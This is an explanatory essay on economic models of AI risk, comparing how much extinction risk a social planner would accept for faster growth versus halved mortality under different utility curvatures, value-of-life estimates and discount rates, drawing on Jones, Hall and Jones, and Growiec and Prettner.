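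Hall and Jones calculate that in 1950, preventing one death among Americans in their early forties through extra health spending cost about $160,000 in 2000 dollars. By 2000 the cost had risen about twelvefold, to $1.9 million, while resources per person had only about tripled. In 2000, an extra year of life cost about $8,000 for children under five, $52,000 for people in their early forties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. *The Value of Medical Spending in the United States, 1960-2000* likewise concludes that spending on older Americans was growing much faster than their life expectancy.

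Hall and Jones suspect that their estimates overstate the cost of extra years of life. Their model projects a life expectancy of 81.5 in 2050, while the earlier trend of 1.7 more years each decade would take it to 85.5. So far the model's projection has been closer. American life expectancy was 79.0 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026). A straight line from 76.9 in 2000 to 81.5 in 2050 passes through 79.1 in 2024, while the earlier trend would have reached about 81. The close match may be partly luck, since the model is not designed to predict epidemics or drug overdoses.

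The rising cost of extra years matters for AI because Jones supposes that AI halves the mortality rate, without asking what this would take. In the formula that Hall and Jones fit to American data, technology (z) and spending (h) multiply each other, so doubling what a dollar of health care achieves has the same effect as doubling the number of dollars. Technology therefore has the same diminishing returns as money. For young children and the middle-aged, θ is between 0.25 and 0.40, so the product of technology and spending would have to rise 6-fold to 16-fold to halve the mortality rate. At 10% growth a year, this would take about 17 to 28 years. For the oldest groups, θ is 0.042, and the product would have to rise about 15 million-fold, which would take more than 160 years at the same rate.

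These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data behind it, on the assumption that AI would produce more of the kind of progress that medicine made between 1950 and 2000. Much of that progress came from treating particular diseases, such as heart disease, and did little to reduce mortality among people in their nineties. A treatment that slowed ageing itself could make θ much larger at old ages, but we can't estimate how likely AI is to find one from fifty years of American health data.

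## Evidence on whether the value of a life-year outpaces income

If γ is 2, what people will pay for an extra year of life should rise roughly twice as fast as their consumption. Economists can test this by comparing what people pay for safety at different dates and at different incomes. Hall and Jones thought in 2007 that the evidence supported their view, but most later work finds that the amount people will pay rises about as fast as income or more slowly.

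### How fast the value should rise

In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), the well-being in the year divided by the well-being from one more dollar. When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v per cent, where v is the value of a year in years of consumption, and u′(c) falls by γ per cent. The money value of a year therefore rises by the sum of the two:

elasticity of the value of a year = γ + 1/v(c).

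For the average American, v is 6, so the elasticity is about 2.2 if γ is 2 and about 1.2 with log utility. When γ is 1 or more, v grows as people get richer, so 1/v shrinks and the elasticity falls towards γ. It can't fall below γ at any income where life is better than death.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption however rich people become. With v at 6, the elasticity is 1 when γ is 5/6. Only if γ is higher than that does a year of life become worth more years of consumption as people get richer.

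The data don't measure exactly the quantities in the formula. Most studies estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which covers all of a person's remaining years. The VSL rises at the same rate as the value of one year if the number of remaining years stays the same, and faster if people are also living longer. Studies also usually record income, not consumption. If a 1% rise in income raises consumption by only 0.8%, a γ of 2 will produce a measured income elasticity of 1.7, and log utility will produce one of 0.9.

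### Two studies of countries getting richer

Hall and Jones cited two studies in which the value of life grew about twice as fast as income. Both estimate the value of life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If an industry each year has one more death per 10,000 workers than other industries and pays comparable workers $500 more, its workers accept $500 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which gives a VSL of $5 million.

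Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) for American men aged 18 to 45, using five censuses. The VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. This implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per head, or about 2 after adjusting for the fall in the average risk at work. The uncertainty is large because there are only five dates. In one version, the margin of error around the adjusted figure runs from 0.6 to 3.5.

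Some of the rise in the VSL over those forty years probably came from better prospects in old age rather than from higher incomes. Costa and Kahn point out that a young worker has more to lose if he can expect a longer and healthier retirement, whatever his wage, and the yearly death rate at age 65 fell from 3% to 2% between 1940 and 1980. They still regard their estimate of the trend as a lower bound, partly because their wage data leave out benefits, which became a larger part of workers' pay.

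Their elasticity also implied a VSL of $8.5 million to $12.1 million for 2000, in 2002 dollars. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which draws on studies from 2009 to 2023, gives a base value of $8.5 million for the United States in 2022. That matches the bottom of the earlier range only before adjusting for twenty years of inflation and rising incomes. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that the VSL has not kept growing as fast as it did in the mid-twentieth century.

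The other study followed Taiwan from 1982 to 1997. Hall and Jones cited an unpublished version from 2000, "Survival is a Luxury Good". The published version, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022), reaches a different conclusion. It reports that the VSL rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60% and GDP per head by about two and a half times. Comparing the VSL directly with household earnings gives an income elasticity between about 2 and 5.

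Hammitt and colleagues don't trust this comparison, because a worker's VSL depends on which job he takes. The relationship between wages and risk shifted over the period, and workers moved to different points on it, so the average VSL in a given year reflects the jobs on offer as well as what workers want. To separate the two, they predicted how dangerous a job each worker would take, given his age, education, household and other characteristics. They then used that year's wages to calculate the worker's VSL, and compared workers with different household incomes across all sixteen years. The elasticity fell to between 0.75 and 0.91, or between 0.65 and 0.73 with a simpler statistical method. They add that Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same problem with job choice.

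The correction has its own weakness, because the wage equation assumes that in any one year a given extra risk raises every worker's pay by the same percentage. This makes a worker's VSL proportional to his wage, so comparing workers within the same year can hardly produce an elasticity much above 1. Only the comparison across years could do that, and the final estimate mixes the two.

Some evidence over time also doesn't depend on job choice. Hammitt and colleagues mention surveys from 2005 and 2016 in which residents of the Chinese city of Chengdu said what they would pay to reduce a risk of death. The answers imply an elasticity of 3. Two surveys in one fast-changing city can't settle much, but they are a reason not to dismiss the high figures entirely.

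### Comparisons between people and between countries

Far more studies compare richer and poorer people, or richer and poorer countries. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. Later reviews of wage studies raised the top of the range to about 1. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found an average of about 1 among surveys, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 after controlling for other differences between the studies. Surveys that compare respondents within one country often give less than 0.5. An American wage study by Kniesner and colleagues found higher elasticities, about 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers and 1.2 for the highest-paid.

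The elasticity seems to be lower in rich countries. Masterman and Viscusi put it at about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poor ones. American regulators typically assume 0.4 to 0.6 when they adjust the VSL for growth. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, consider this range well supported but "nonsensical" for much poorer populations. For example, in a country where people consume a fiftieth of what Americans do, or $800 a year, an elasticity of 0.5 implies a VSL of $1.4 million, so each of 40 remaining years would be worth 44 years of consumption. An elasticity of 2 gives an equally strange result, a VSL of $4,000, so each year would be worth about six weeks of consumption.

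Log utility accounts for part of this pattern. At a fiftieth of American consumption, v is only about 2.1, so the elasticity is about 1.5, compared with 1.2 in the United States. But most studies of rich countries report an elasticity below 1, which log utility can't produce.

In 2025 the OECD recommended an elasticity of 1, and suggested that analysts also try 0.5 within the group of rich countries and 1.5 within the group of poor and middle-income ones. These recommendations come from a study that *Evaluating the economic benefits of environmental policies that save lives* (2025), an announcement by EAERE, an association of environmental economists, calls the largest meta-analysis of VSL studies ever attempted. Income explains only some of the variation in VSL. The base value for the European Union is $8.4 million, almost the same as the American one, although Americans are considerably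 richer.

| Source | Elasticity | Curvature (γ) this implies if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, corrected for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Viscusi and Aldy, wage studies in ten countries | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, surveys in affluent countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| OECD, recommended value | 1 | 0.8 |

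### Kaplow's puzzle

The last column of the table is a problem for economics generally, not only for Jones. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, noted that economists, especially in finance, estimate γ at more than 1 and often much more. The elasticity of the VSL has to be at least as high as γ, so it should also be above 1, but the estimates he had were 0.5 to 0.6. If people were so cautious with money because extra dollars quickly become less useful to them, rich people should be willing to pay enormous sums for safety, and they don't seem to be.

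The gap is smaller if γ is lower than finance suggests. Chetty's estimates from hours worked centre on about 1, as do economics estimates from attitudes to risk once corrected for publication bias. In *Life and growth*, Jones lists two studies of how people time their spending that are consistent with a γ below 1, although he thinks the traditional view favours a higher value. With a γ of 1, the predicted elasticity is 1.2, while most estimates are between 0.5 and 1. Errors in the data could plausibly account for much of that difference.

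The difference between income and consumption also helps explain the gap, especially in comparisons between individuals. Someone who has an unusually good year will save part of the extra money, so their standard of living rises by less than their income. But for this alone to reduce the 2.2 that γ = 2 predicts to 0.55, consumption would have to rise by only 0.25% for each 1% rise in income, which is implausibly small as a general rule.

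Evans and Smith, whose argument Hammitt and colleagues summarise, showed that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can vary their hours of work, or if consumption and work go together closely enough. Somebody who earns more by working longer hours, for instance, may also get more use out of an extra dollar because they now pay for childcare and ready meals. Their marginal utility then falls by less than γ alone would suggest. This could reconcile a γ of 2 with the low elasticities, but it makes those elasticities a poor guide to a world in which incomes rise without extra work. If AI made people rich and left them with less work to do, an extra dollar might lose its usefulness faster than the VSL studies imply.

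### The record on health spending

Hall and Jones also predicted that a growing share of income should go to health. In the main version of their model, the optimal share reaches 33% in 2050. They measure income as consumption plus government purchases, which make up roughly 85% of American GDP. Actual health spending in 2025 was 18.4% of GDP, or about 22% of income on their measure.

Actual health spending is below the model's path. The best shares of GDP for different values of γ are about equal around 2010, and the share for near-log utility then falls gradually to 23% by 2050. The best share in the main version must therefore have been at least 23% by about 2010, and it rises after that. If actual spending keeps growing at its pace of the past 25 years, it will reach about 28% of GDP in 2050, between the figures for near-log utility and for γ = 2. Spending has also grown more slowly than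 some people expected. The Incidental Economist used a June 2009 projection by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers to estimate that health spending would reach 30% of GDP by about 2035. The share would now have to rise by more than 11 percentage points in ten years to reach 30%.

Health's share has risen outside America too. Jones found that it went up between 1970 and 2006 in all 19 rich countries that reported figures for both years. Health also grew from about 7% of American research and development in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. We would expect this if people increasingly wanted longer lives more than other things, but Jones concedes that research may simply have followed health spending that was rising for other reasons. Some rich countries also fit the pattern badly. The Incidental Economist points to Norway and Luxembourg, which spent far less on health than expected for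 their incomes.

The oil-price study by Acemoglu and colleagues is harder to explain away. They found that hospital spending rose by only 0.7% for each 1% of extra local income. Jones replies that the income changes were temporary, so people would have saved much of the money, and that the changes were local, so they would not have affected the few insurance plans on offer. Both points are reasonable, but the oil boom lasted most of a decade, and nobody living through it could know when it would end.

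Hall and Jones had also blamed insurance for a similar result among individuals, whose health spending rises by much less than 1% for each 1% of extra income. They expected the effect of income to appear "if one looks hard enough and carefully enough". As a hint of it, they mention that better-paid people with desk jobs seem to exercise more, even though an hour of their time is worth more. But these people may also be better educated or have more control over their working day, so this is weak evidence.

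Insurance can explain low elasticities only in health spending. Insurers don't decide how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or what people say in surveys they would give up for a smaller risk of death, and the elasticities from those sources are also mostly 1 or lower.

### What changes if the elasticity is near 1

Taken together, the VSL studies fit log utility (γ = 1), or a slightly lower γ, much better than they fit γ = 2. In *Life and growth*, Jones calculates that concern for safety comes to dominate economic growth if γ is above about 1.3, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.5 for the average American. Costa and Kahn's estimate just reaches this level, but most of the others are lower.

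If the elasticity is exactly 1 and v is 6, the constant in the utility function is zero and flow utility is 6·c^(1/6). Well-being then has no upper limit and doubles whenever consumption rises 64-fold, which takes about 42 years at 10% growth. If the elasticity is 0.6, a 14-fold rise in consumption is enough to double well-being.

The table below gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that a planner would accept for a 64-fold rise in consumption, alone and with a doubling of lifespan. The figures omit discounting.

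| Elasticity today | γ | Utility of a year after the rise (today = 6) | Highest risk for growth alone | Highest risk if lives also double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 7.0 | 14% | 57% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 10.2 | 41% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 12.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 22.9 | 74% | 87% |

Longer lives double the total in every row. When the elasticity γ is 2, they account for nearly all of the planner's potential gain and quadruple the acceptable risk. When γ is 1, the rise in consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra years. When γ is 0.6, the rise in consumption is worth considerably more, and longer lives add only 13 percentage points to an acceptable risk that was already very high.

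A low elasticity weakens the case for giving longevity special weight, but it doesn't make the planner more careful. In Jones's simplest model, where AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, the planner stops when v reaches 10. With an elasticity of 1, v stays at 6 forever and the planner never stops. Jones had already found the same thing in *Life and growth* for γ below 1. If the danger threatens everyone at once, the economy keeps growing until the disaster, which eventually happens "with probability one". Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to think that γ is higher at very high incomes, even if it is below 1 today.

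All the studies compare people at today's incomes or lower ones, but the planner has to judge lives that are many times richer. The OECD warns that its method is especially uncertain for countries with very high incomes. Even if the elasticity is 1 among people who consume $20,000 or $80,000 a year, well-being could still have a ceiling that only begins to matter at $1 million.

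## How longer lives raise the tolerable risk of catastrophe

The evidence on the value of life leaves the curvature of utility uncertain. That curvature strongly affects how much risk of catastrophe a planner would accept for faster growth alone, but it has much less effect on the risk worth accepting for longer lives. Jones compares the two cases in the second model of his 2023 working paper, where AI can speed up growth, lower the death rate, or do both.

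### Adding up everyone's years

In this model the planner adds up the flow utility of everyone alive at every future date. The population starts at N₀ and grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m. Consumption per person, c, grows at a constant rate g, and time preference ρ reduces the weight of later years. Total welfare is

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · N₀e^((b−m)t) · u(c) dt.

The two exponentials combine into N₀e^(−rt), where r = ρ − b + m is the effective discount rate.

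If society adopts AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise growth and mortality change for good. Death counts as zero, so expected welfare with AI is (1 − δ) times welfare in the world where people survive. The planner is indifferent when this equals welfare without AI, which gives the risk cutoff

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

The size of today's population multiplies both welfare totals, so it cancels out.

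In the simplest model, society could run the AI for a few years and then stop. Here it must either adopt AI permanently or never use it, and incomes now grow at the usual 2% a year even without AI. This ordinary growth makes the gamble less attractive. For growth of 10% a year, a planner with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of about 12% if incomes would otherwise stand still, but less than 5% if they would otherwise grow at 2%.

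### The central case by hand

At γ = 2, with today's consumption set at 1, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. Consumption after t years is e^(gt), so flow utility is then 7 − e^(−gt), and the integral comes to

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

for each person alive today. The first term is what welfare would be if everybody lived at the utility ceiling from now on. The second is the shortfall, the well-being that people miss because their consumption is still limited. Faster growth can only shrink the shortfall, while lower mortality raises the first term.

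Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1% and mortality at 1%, so r is 2%. Halving mortality reduces r to 1.5%. The formula then gives:

- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325
- with 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- with 10% growth and halved mortality: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0

The cutoff for growth alone is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. With halved mortality as well, it is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0%.

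The shortfall without AI is only 25 units out of a possible 350, and growth of 10% a year removes two thirds of it. Infinite consumption starting today, which economists call a singularity, would remove the rest and raise the cutoff to just 7.1%. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth "would be just as good" as a singularity, which is nearly true at γ = 2.

If AI halves mortality and leaves growth at 2%, welfare is 466.7 − 1/0.035, or 438.1, and the cutoff is 25.8%. Jones does not report this case, but it follows from the formula. Longer lives alone would therefore bring 113 of the 133 units of welfare that the planner stands to gain from faster growth and longer lives together. Faster growth alone would bring 17, and the other 3 come from having both.

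For this planner, small medical improvements can be worth as much as large increases in growth. Cutting the mortality rate from 1% to about 0.91%, which adds ten years to life expectancy, is worth as much as a fivefold increase in the growth rate. Cutting it to 0.86%, which adds 16 years, is worth as much as infinite consumption.

### How much depends on curvature

The table gives the cutoffs from the 2023 working paper and adds a column, calculated from the same formula, for halved mortality with ordinary growth. Jones uses a γ of 1.01 to approximate log utility.

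| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Halved mortality, 2% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

As γ rises from 1 to 3, the cutoff for faster growth falls from 35% to less than 2%, while the cutoff for halved mortality barely changes. Without knowing which value of γ is right, we can therefore say very little about how much risk faster growth would justify, but in this model halving mortality would justify a risk of about 25% either way.

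With near-log utility, the two benefits also reinforce each other. Faster growth alone adds 189 units of welfare and halved mortality alone adds 138, but together they add 467, well above the sum of 327. Well-being keeps rising in this case, so the extra years come when life is much better than today. At γ = 2, an extra year is worth nearly the same whether growth is fast or slow, because well-being soon nears its ceiling either way.

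The figure of 25% is what remains when consumption stops mattering. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, the utility ceiling is 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.1 at γ = 11. At a very high γ, every year holds about 6 units of well-being however much people consume. Welfare is then 6/r, the 6 cancels out of the cutoff, and

δ* = 1 − r(with AI)/r(without AI) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

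At γ = 2, the cutoff for halved mortality is slightly higher than this, at 25.8%, because most of the added years come far in the future, when ordinary growth will have made people a little better off than they are today.

Halving mortality doubles life expectancy, but the planner won't accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange because it discounts the extra years. With no births and a time preference of 1%, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, after discounting, and a life expectancy of 200 years is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels this gain of one third. Even if AI brought 10% growth and eliminated every other cause of death, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be only 53%, because the planner would still discount at 1% a year.

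The value of a year of life, v, also has a much smaller proportional effect on the cutoff when AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. At γ = 2, lowering v from 6 to 4.5 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 6.3% for growth alone, and from 29.0% to 30.2% for growth with halved mortality. Doubling v from 6 to 12 lowers the cutoffs to 2.6% and 27.2%. The effect is smaller with halved mortality because people who value life more highly lose more from extinction but also gain more from medicine, and the two nearly cancel.

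### Why mortality and extinction are "in the same units"

The reason Jones gives for the high cutoffs, that mortality and extinction share the same units, is easiest to see when the danger returns every year, as in his simplest model. If h is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the yearly risk of dying from anything else, a person's chance of being alive after T years is

e^(−(h+m)T).

The formula includes only the sum of ordinary mortality and extinction risk. Suppose AI cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year but brings an extinction risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of living another 50 years is 61% with or without AI. These changes cancel out regardless of γ or the dollar value of a year of life. Jones makes this point in his 2025 slides, saying that each person dies from either cancer or AI.

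Consumption is different because the planner has to convert it into well-being first, which is why v(c) appears in the simplest model's rule for keeping the AI running, h·v(c) < g. A summary for non-economists of a later draft by Jones extends this rule to an AI that also makes the population grow at a rate n while it runs, for instance through better medicine. Population growth is subtracted from the extinction risk, so the rule becomes (h − n)·v(c) < g. With 10% growth in consumption and a 2% yearly risk, the planner refuses to start the AI under the original rule. If the AI also adds 0.5% a year to the population, the effective risk is 1.5%. The expected loss then falls from 12% of a year's consumption to 9%, below the 10% gain, and the planner starts the AI. If n is as large as h, the planner never has a reason to stop.

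When the risk of extinction comes all at once, lower mortality no longer offsets it year by year. If AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 25% and then halves mortality, a person has a 68% chance of being alive after 20 years, compared with 82% without AI. The chances are equal after about 58 years. After 100 years, they are 45% with AI and 37% without. Accepting the gamble therefore means giving up some chance of living through the next few decades in exchange for a better chance of being alive after that.

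The cutoff depends on how soon medical progress arrives. In the model, the death rate halves on the day society adopts AI. If it halved 20 years later, and growth still rose to 10% immediately, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 23%.

The 2023 formula doesn't count births and deaths separately, only the difference between their rates. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would therefore justify the same 29% risk as one that halved mortality, even though it would not lengthen anyone's life. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) finds it odd to assume that an AI could double lifespans without changing the birth rate. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, by whatever means, the planner would accept a 52% risk.

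Extra years don't have diminishing returns in this model because the planner values the billionth person as much as the first. When harsimony gave less weight to each addition to the population, the acceptable risk fell from 52% to 36% in one version and to 8% in another. The exact figures aren't very informative because they depend on somewhat arbitrary choices about how to measure the starting population. But the drop shows that measuring longer lives and catastrophe in "the same units" depends partly on how we value additional people, as well as on facts about survival.

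### What changed in the published article

The figures so far come from the 2023 working paper. In the published 2024 article, Jones reaches similar conclusions about longer lives but gives lower cutoffs for growth alone. They are 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9% in the working paper. With halved mortality, his cutoff is about 25% when γ is 3.

A different way of adding up welfare can account for this. In the later draft, Jones has the planner calculate each generation's lifetime well-being and then add up the generations. Individuals discount the later years of their own lives at one rate, and the planner applies a separate social discount rate to people born later.

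Faster growth counts for less under this method because future generations, who will be rich anyway, get more weight. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people born a century from now will start life more than seven times as rich as people today, and at γ = 2 they will already be close to the utility ceiling. If individuals discount their own future at 1%, and the social rate is also 1% after allowing for growth in the number of births, the cutoff for 10% growth is about 2.2%.

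Halving mortality, by contrast, benefits every generation in the same proportion. Each person gets about 67 discounted years of life instead of 50, whether they are born today or in 300 years. So at a high γ the cutoff is still 25%, almost regardless of how much weight the planner gives later generations. In the example with two rates of 1%, the cutoff is about 27% at γ = 2 if AI also brings 10% growth. Jones therefore says the result holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The later method also avoids the complication about births, because the gain comes from each person living longer.

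### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion. ("P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI leads to human extinction.) They consider an AI that does every economically valuable job better than people can and takes over the important decisions. In their main case, this AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%.

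With log utility, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. At a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit drops to 0.28%. At 2, it is about 0.001%, or one in 87,000. At 0.7, welfare with AI is infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later, which Jones's one-time risk leaves out. If AI were certain to kill everyone at a known date, their planner would adopt it only if that date were at least 196 years away at a curvature of 1.5, or 42 years away with log utility. They also consider an AI that starts out with good goals but can't be corrected when those goals turn out to be flawed, and so causes extinction after 50 years. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner tolerates a 1.2% chance of this. If the yearly danger keeps rising as the economy grows, the planner never adopts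 the AI.

A planner with curvature above 1 can still accept a substantial risk. At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk for a much smaller increase in growth than in Growiec and Prettner, and that risk is several thousand times what they allow. The main reason for the difference is the level of utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, instead of fitting a constant ū to what people pay for safety. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum.

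This makes life extremely valuable. With log utility, a year of life in their model is worth about 11 years of consumption, close to Jones's 6. At a curvature of 1.5 it is worth about 430 years of consumption, and at 2 about 47,000. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, a year of life would then be worth about $17 million at a curvature of 1.5 and nearly $2 billion at 2. Evidence from wages and surveys suggests a value closer to $250,000. People who valued a year of life at $17 million or more would avoid even small everyday risks of death, so it isn't surprising that they would refuse to risk extinction.

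Growiec and Prettner's model also leaves out longer lives. They do consider that AI might protect humanity from other causes of extinction, such as pandemics and asteroids. They call this equivalent to Jones's exercise with lower mortality, and agree that it would always favour the gamble. They then set it aside because the natural risk of extinction is tiny. They estimate that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers.

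That justifies ignoring asteroids but not cancer. Both risks enter the formula in the same way, but an ordinary person's 1% yearly chance of dying is thousands of times larger than the natural risk of extinction, so AI could reduce it by far more. Growiec and Prettner also say that their results hold only if adopting AI leaves population growth unchanged. A large fall in mortality would violate that condition.

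Longer lives can be added back through the discount rate in their formula, which falls from 3% to 2.5% when mortality falls by half a percentage point. The table shows the effect, first with their own value of life and then with ū chosen so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. All results except those in the first column are new calculations.

| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner, growth only | The same, with lower mortality | Year of life worth 6 years of consumption, growth only | The same, with lower mortality |
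|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 58% | 59% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 17% | 16% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 17% | 8% | 23% |

With a more realistic value of life, their planner is still cautious at a curvature of 1.5 or 2, but would accept a risk of several percent for growth alone. Adding lower mortality to the original figures has an even larger effect, raising the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 from one in 87,000 to about one in six. Their planner sees almost no benefit in getting richer, so it accepts practically all of that risk for the sake of longer lives. The exact figure is 1 − 2.5/3, or 17%. It is lower than Jones's 25% because a planner who discounts at 3% a year cares less about the distant years that better medicine would add.

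## How discounting and the choice of whose years count change the result

Most of the years that better medicine would add lie far in the future, so the discount rate has a large effect on how much risk they can justify. The result also depends on whether the added years go to people alive today, to extra people, or to people who replace others who would otherwise have been born.

### How discounting limits the value of a long life

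For someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50 discounted years, and a life that never ended would be worth 100, so medical advances can at most double its value. At a discount rate of 3%, the same life expectancy is worth 25 discounted years, and a life that never ended would be worth only 33. Discounting limits how valuable a long life can be, much as a γ above 1 limits the value of being rich.

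The table applies the cutoff formula at γ = 2 for four values of time preference minus the birth rate. The 4.9% and 29% are Jones's results, and the other figures are new calculations.

| Time preference minus births | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | 10% growth and no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 52% | any risk below 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 29% | 53% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 22% | 38% |
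| 3% | 5.7% | 18% | 30% |

The discount rate hardly matters for growth alone, but matters a great deal for longer lives. Curvature (γ) showed the opposite pattern, so anyone who thinks 29% is too high could lower it more by disputing the discount rate than by disputing γ.

Jones's rate of 1% seems reasonable. At γ = 2, the evidence on saving implied a time preference of about 1.8% a year, and subtracting the roughly 1% that American births add to the population each year gives a little under 1%. The 2% to 4% described as typical of the American and British governments in the summary of Jones's later draft is higher, but government rates often include an allowance for people getting richer, which is already in the model through γ.

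There is also a case for a lower rate. Bostrom points out that a model that already includes a death rate should not count the risk of dying again in the discount rate, which leaves only pure impatience. Impatience is easier to defend when people choose for themselves than when a planner chooses for people not yet born, whose years will matter as much to them as ours do to us.

### Why less discounting lowers one cutoff and raises the other

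Jones tests a much lower discount rate by setting the rate of time preference minus the birth rate at −0.45%, so births more than offset impatience. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% a year with today's mortality and 0.05% with halved mortality. He assumes here that AI brings infinite consumption immediately, and says that 10% growth gives very similar results.

| Curvature (γ) | Infinite consumption, usual discounting | Infinite consumption, low discounting | With halved mortality, usual discounting | With halved mortality, low discounting |
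|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, a planner who cares more about the future accepts less than half as much risk as one who cares less if AI brings only infinite consumption, but three times as much if AI also halves mortality.

Infinite consumption can only remove the shortfall below the utility ceiling. Ordinary growth would remove most of that shortfall within a century or two, so giving more weight to later centuries adds little to the gain. With the lower discount rate, the shortfall rises from 25 units to 39, and it could never exceed 50. Total well-being at the utility ceiling rises much more, from 350 units to 1,273. The cutoff falls because the gain is now a smaller part of what humanity would be risking. If the effective discount rate went to zero, the cutoff would too.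 Jones compares this to the argument of the philosopher William MacAskill, who urges people in *What We Owe the Future* to give great weight to later generations.

The benefit of lower mortality, in contrast, keeps growing. Because the birth rate stays the same in Jones's model, the population growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. At a discount rate of 0.05%, total welfare with AI is 7/0.0005, or 14,000 units, compared with 1,234 units without it. The cutoff is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91%.

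Half of those 14,000 units come from more than 1,386 years in the future, when there would be about a thousand times as many people as without AI. The 91% cutoff also depends on an arbitrary choice of rate. Jones needed a rate slightly above −0.5% to keep the total finite, but −0.40% would have given a cutoff of 84%, and −0.49% would have given 98%. So the table is good evidence that patience makes longer lives more attractive in this model, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much risk a patient planner should accept.

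### More people or longer lives

Jones recognises that a constant birth rate makes the population grow faster permanently, and offers another example to show that his result doesn't depend on this. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and nobody discounts anything. Welfare in a typical year is then

W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c).

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare if everyone survives, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. With 100 million births a year, for example, the population would rise from 10 billion to 20 billion and stay there.

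This example removes the endless growth, but the population still ends up twice as large. A stricter test holds population growth fixed, so that births fall by as much as deaths. The formula uses only the number of people alive at each date and how much they consume. If every death avoided means one fewer birth, the population is the same size with or without AI, and the planner gains nothing from lower mortality. The cutoff is then 4.9%, the same as for growth alone.

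The planner can also count only the people alive today. Births then drop out of the discount rate, which becomes time preference plus mortality. Lower mortality is valuable again because it keeps these people alive longer.

The table compares these cases at γ = 2, with AI raising growth to 10% and halving mortality. The rate of time preference is 2%, and birth and death rates are 1% each, so the population would stay constant without AI.

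| What the planner assumes | Population after 500 years, compared with no AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The birth rate stays the same | 12 times as large | 29% |
| The number of births each year stays the same | 1.9 times as large | 21% |
| Population growth stays the same | the same | 4.9% |
| Only people alive today count | irrelevant | 22% |

The 22% cutoff for people alive today depends on how impatient they are. It would be 29% if their rate of time preference were 1%, and 52% if they didn't discount the future.

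Adding up whole lifetimes, as Jones does in the later draft, doesn't restore the gain when population stays fixed. If lives double in length and births halve, each future generation has half as many members, each with 67 discounted years of life instead of 50, so the generation's total well-being falls by a third.

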